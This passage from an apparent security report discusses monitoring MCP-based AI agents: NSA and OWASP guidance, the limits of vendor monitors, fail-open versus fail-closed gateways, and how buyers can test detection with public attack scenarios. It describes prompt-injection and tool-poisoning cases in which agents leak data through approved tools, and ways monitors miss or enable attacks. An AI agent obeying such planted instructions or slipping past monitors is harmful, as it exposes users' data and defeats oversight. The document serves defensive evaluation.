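### What the NSA and OWASP recommend

The NSA's advice is for organisations that deploy MCP as well as developers, and it covers far more than the specification's. It recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the organisation has already vetted the tool. It also recommends running tools in sandboxes with only the access they need, and filtering outgoing connections to allow only specific destinations. In the WhatsApp and invoice attacks, the data left through approved channels, so such a filter would probably not have stopped it.

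For private data, the agency prefers a server that the organisation runs itself. This keeps the data away from an outside operator but puts the server's code on the organisation's own machines, so the advice on sandboxing matters more.

For monitoring, the NSA recommends that organisations log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and send the logs to the systems their security teams already use. It also recommends that they keep an inventory of agents and tools, and scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers.

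OWASP has published two lists of risks, one of which covers MCP. That list, still in beta, includes tool poisoning, compromised software suppliers, unapproved servers, and a lack of audit records. To address the lack of audit records, OWASP recommends keeping detailed, unalterable logs of tool calls and changes to context.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a broader list for agents. It introduces categories that include hijacked goals, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and failures that cascade through automated systems. Another category covers people who approve harmful actions because an agent explained them persuasively. A company can use the lists to check whether it has overlooked a type of attack, but the lists don't test products, so a product can address a category and still miss most attacks in it.

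The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, issued its own MCP guidance in March 2026. The guidance covers deployment and the supply of tools, and recommends changes to the protocol (CoSAI, 2026). The group says it is working with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers to keep its proposals practical.

None of these documents is a law, but a company can make parts of them binding through contracts, for instance by requiring a supplier to give notice before changing a tool's description. General laws on data protection may also apply after a leak, whoever wrote the hostile text.

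### What an outside company can take on

A monitoring company's main advantage is that it can connect events from products whose makers each see only their own part. In the invoice scenario, the agent's platform holds the analyst's question, the tool gateway holds the outgoing bank check, and the company's network filter records where the data went. A monitor that receives all three can notice that the invoices don't belong. If it has many customers, it could also spot a changed tool description at one of them and warn the rest. It can also supply staff that a small business may not have to maintain inventories and investigate alerts.

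The July revision of MCP makes some of this easier. Requests to servers over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse a call without opening its contents, as the Model Context Protocol project explains. The header is enough to enforce a rule that bars an agent from a payments tool. It wouldn't have helped in the invoice scenario, where the agent called an approved tool and only the contents were wrong. The requirement also doesn't apply to local servers that communicate without web requests.

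The revision removed the protocol's session identifier, which may make it harder to link events. A monitor that used the identifier to group an agent's calls needs a replacement, such as a trace identifier sent with each request. The revision also began phasing out MCP's logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months.

An outside company can't change how readily the customer's model follows a planted instruction. The best monitors in *ORBIT* stopped roughly five out of six attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A monitor that did the same for Nova Pro would cut its attack success rate from 49.7% to 8.3%, which is still about twenty times the rate for Claude Fable 5 with no monitor. The figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of monitor.

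The company also can't judge events that don't reach it. *guardscope* found that a basic gateway checks only one of 15 kinds of action. Some vendors claim to solve part of this by finding agents automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* says Prisma AIRS can do this for agents in cloud services, custom software and third-party systems. After finding an agent, the monitor still needs its tool calls and the user's request.

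Some decisions have to stay with the customer even if the monitor receives all the data. The monitoring vendor can report that an agent sent thirty invoices to a fraud-checking service, but only the customer can say whether that service should have them. The customer also chooses the model, the tools and each agent's permissions, which determine how much damage a missed attack can do.

### The trust a monitor requires

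A monitor that can recognise stolen data usually has to read it. The NSA recommends logging the exact parameters of every call, and those logs would contain the invoices in one scenario and the passport numbers in the other. The agency also suggests storing hashes of tool results where feasible. A hash can prove that a result hasn't changed, but it doesn't show what the result contained, so a monitor looking for hostile text needs the full text. The customer therefore has to ask what the vendor stores, for how long, and which of its staff can read it.

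A monitor with the power to block actions creates a different risk when it fails. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification requires every component to refuse a call when an error occurs, while Copilot Studio allows an action if an outside monitor doesn't respond. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time would be unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. During those hours, agents under the gateway rule would be unable to use their tools, and agents in Copilot Studio would keep working unchecked.

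Neither rule is right for every agent. A company might accept unchecked searches of public websites but want unchecked payments blocked. The contract should specify which rule applies, and the customer should be able to change it for each tool.

A compromised monitor could do more harm than a failed one. An attacker who controlled it could read the data it collects, suppress alerts and allow hostile actions. Some monitors can also edit a tool call or send a message to the agent, so an attacker could use one to plant instructions. If the vendor serves many companies from a single system, one break-in could expose all of them. The NSA describes existing security proxies built for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises care when they handle sensitive data.

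A customer can reduce this exposure by giving the monitor only the access its job requires. A monitor that only raises alerts doesn't need the login credentials of the agents it watches or the power to edit their calls. The customer can also keep its own copy of the logs so it can investigate the vendor as well as the agents.

Vendors also profit from concern about these attacks. They discovered many of the known cases and help write the guidance. Zenity's technology chief was among the expert reviewers of OWASP's list for agents, along with staff from Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon. Their involvement doesn't make the list wrong, since people who build monitors know the subject well. But a vendor's claim that its product covers a category on the list is not independent evidence that the product works. The NSA forbids using its guidance for advertising or product endorsement.

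### How a buyer could check a vendor's claims

A buyer can first ask the vendor for a written measurement of the product's coverage at the position it will occupy in the buyer's system. The measurement should list which kinds of action the product checks before they happen, which it only records, and which it misses. The buyer can then have a test agent perform a known set of actions and compare the vendor's log with a record from a separate sensor, as Toyoda and colleagues did.

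A vendor's claim that its product can find agents is also easy to test. Without telling the vendor, the buyer can set up several harmless agents, including some that contact a model provider directly, and count how many the product reports.

To test detection, the buyer should specify the attacks in advance. The list can start with published cases such as the calculator, the WhatsApp rug pull and the invoice scenario. Shaikh and Montaruli have also released *mcpvenom*, the software that runs their 45 scenarios. Its decoy server lets the buyer check whether data escaped without having to rely on the monitor's reports. The tests should run on an isolated system with invented data.

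How much the test can show depends heavily on the model. At the rates in the study, one run of all 45 scenarios without a monitor would produce about 22 successful attacks on Nova Pro and probably none on Claude Fable 5. A perfect score with Fable 5 would therefore be almost no evidence that the monitor works. The buyer needs results with and without the monitor on a model that sometimes fails, and then a check on the model it plans to use. Even if the monitor stopped all 22 attacks on Nova Pro, its true miss rate could be as high as about 13%.

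The 45 scenarios also leave gaps. Four describe a mechanism, such as registering a new tool during a session, without carrying it out. Each scenario uses a single user request, and attacks between agents ran only in AG2. A buyer worried about rug pulls or agent-to-agent corruption would need separate tests. Because the scenarios are public, a vendor may have tuned its product to them. An independent tester should therefore also keep some attacks secret, as Apollo Research did when it tested Claude Code's auto mode.

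The same trial should include several weeks of the company's ordinary work, with blocking switched off at first. Staff can label a sample of the alerts to find out how many are false, and note how long each takes to review. The buyer should then disconnect the monitor to see whether the agents stop or carry on. The vendor's product and the buyer's tools change often, so the buyer would have to repeat the main tests after major updates.
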